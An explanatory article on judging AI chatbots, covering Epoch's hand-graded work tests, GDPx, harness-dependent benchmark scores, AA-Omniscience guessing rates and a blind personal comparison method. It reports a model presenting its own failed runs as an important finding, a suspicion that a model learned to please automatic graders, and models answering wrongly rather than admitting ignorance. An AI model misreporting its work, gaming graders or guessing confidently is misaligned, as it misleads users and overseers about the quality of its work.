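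For these tests, Epoch marks a model's work against the requirements it would apply to an employee's. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. An employee who handed in such work would have had to redo it, so the score doesn't mean that either model could do 65% of the job. In one experiment, Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable crammed in too much information.

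In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were nearly tied on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable scored 82% on Epoch's work and Astra scored 65%. None of the six models in the test met the standard for employees. Astra scored higher than its predecessor on the index, but its average on Epoch's work was no higher than its predecessor's had been in October.

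Users' opinions fit this result better than they fit the index. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was mostly negative. People found that it could solve extremely hard problems but often misunderstood what they wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". A model that misunderstands a request also produces worse work, so the problem is not only one of tone.

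Mowshowitz suspects that Astra has learned to produce what an automatic grader will reward. That could explain why Astra did worse on Epoch's tasks, which staff graded by hand. But other evidence counts against this suspicion.

| Comparison in November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Nearly tied |
| Epoch's own work | Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 points |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra ahead |

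The research firm SemiAnalysis and 14 partners built GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering. Astra's biggest gain was in the alignment field, where it scored 37.6% and Fable scored 9.3%. According to Mowshowitz, much of this came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Some users might find a model that keeps asking permission annoying, but doing so raised Astra's score on this test.

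Epoch's October test also used a small sample, with only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch marks each task on many points, so the scores contain more information than 11 passes or failures, but one or two unusual tasks could still account for much of the 17-point gap. The gap is good evidence about work similar to Epoch's tasks but weaker evidence about other work.

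A benchmark score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on an abstract reasoning test with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with a different connection called a Provider Adapter. The higher score is closer to the model's capability. Someone whose own software resembles the standard version could reasonably think OpenAI's headline score of 99.9% oversold the model.

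### What a user can judge

Users are the best judges of what they want from a chatbot. They can tell whether its tone suits them, whether an answer is too long, and whether it did what they asked. They can also judge results that are easy to check, such as whether a program runs or a spreadsheet formula gives the right total. Experts can judge much more within their own field, if they take the time to check.

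Users are much worse at noticing rare errors, omissions and false statements about subjects they don't know. For example, a guess can read exactly like knowledge. Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026, that share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

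To see what this means for a user, suppose that all four models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. (In reality, they know different amounts.)

| Model | Right | Wrong | Admits not knowing | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60 | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 4 | 36 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 2 | 38 | 3% |

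Astra and Argon are equally knowledgeable in this example, and Argon's answers are far more trustworthy. But a user who doesn't check the answers would probably think Astra is the most knowledgeable, because it answers 84 questions, and Argon the least, because it answers 62. The test questions are difficult, so the models should guess less often on everyday ones, and a chatbot that can search the web has less need to guess. The models also ran at different effort settings, so small differences in these rates mean little.

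A user can check for this flaw by asking questions about their own street, employer or specialism that a chatbot probably can't answer, and seeing whether it admits that it doesn't know.

### A fair personal comparison

Many people try a new chatbot on the tasks that their old one failed. This favours the new one. If both succeed half the time and chance decides which tasks they fail, the new chatbot will solve about half of the old one's failures, while the old one has scored zero on them by definition. A fairer test takes some care:

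1. **Collect the tasks first.** Take the last 40 suitable jobs, including the ones that went well, and write down what a correct result would contain.
2. **Match the conditions.** Use the products and effort settings intended for everyday work. Start a new chat for each task, paste in the same text, and turn off memory and personal instructions unless they are part of what the test is comparing.
3. **Note which model answered.** Set aside any reply that came from a fallback model, or count it separately as part of the product's performance.
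4. **Hide the names.** Ask a friend to label each pair of answers 1 and 2 by tossing a coin.
5. **Check the facts before judging the style.** Voters tend to favour long answers, so mark each one as right or wrong against the notes, and only then choose the one that is nicer to read.
6. **Repeat a few tasks.** Several runs show how much the answers vary by chance, but ten runs of one task don't count as ten tasks.

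Suppose both chatbots succeed on 24 of the 40 tasks and both fail on 4. Only the other 12 help to separate them. If they were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is:

2 × (66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 4%

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get 10, 11 or 12 wins out of 12, and 4,096 is the number of possible results. A 10–2 split is therefore fairly good evidence of a real difference. A split at least as uneven as 9–3 would happen by chance about 15% of the time, so after a 9–3 result it would make sense to choose the cheaper or more pleasant chatbot, or to test more tasks.

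Forty short tasks won't show how well a chatbot performs in a long conversation, so anyone who uses it that way should include a few longer tasks. Saving the tasks and answers, with the date, model and settings, lets users rerun the same tasks and compare the results if the chatbot seems worse after an update.
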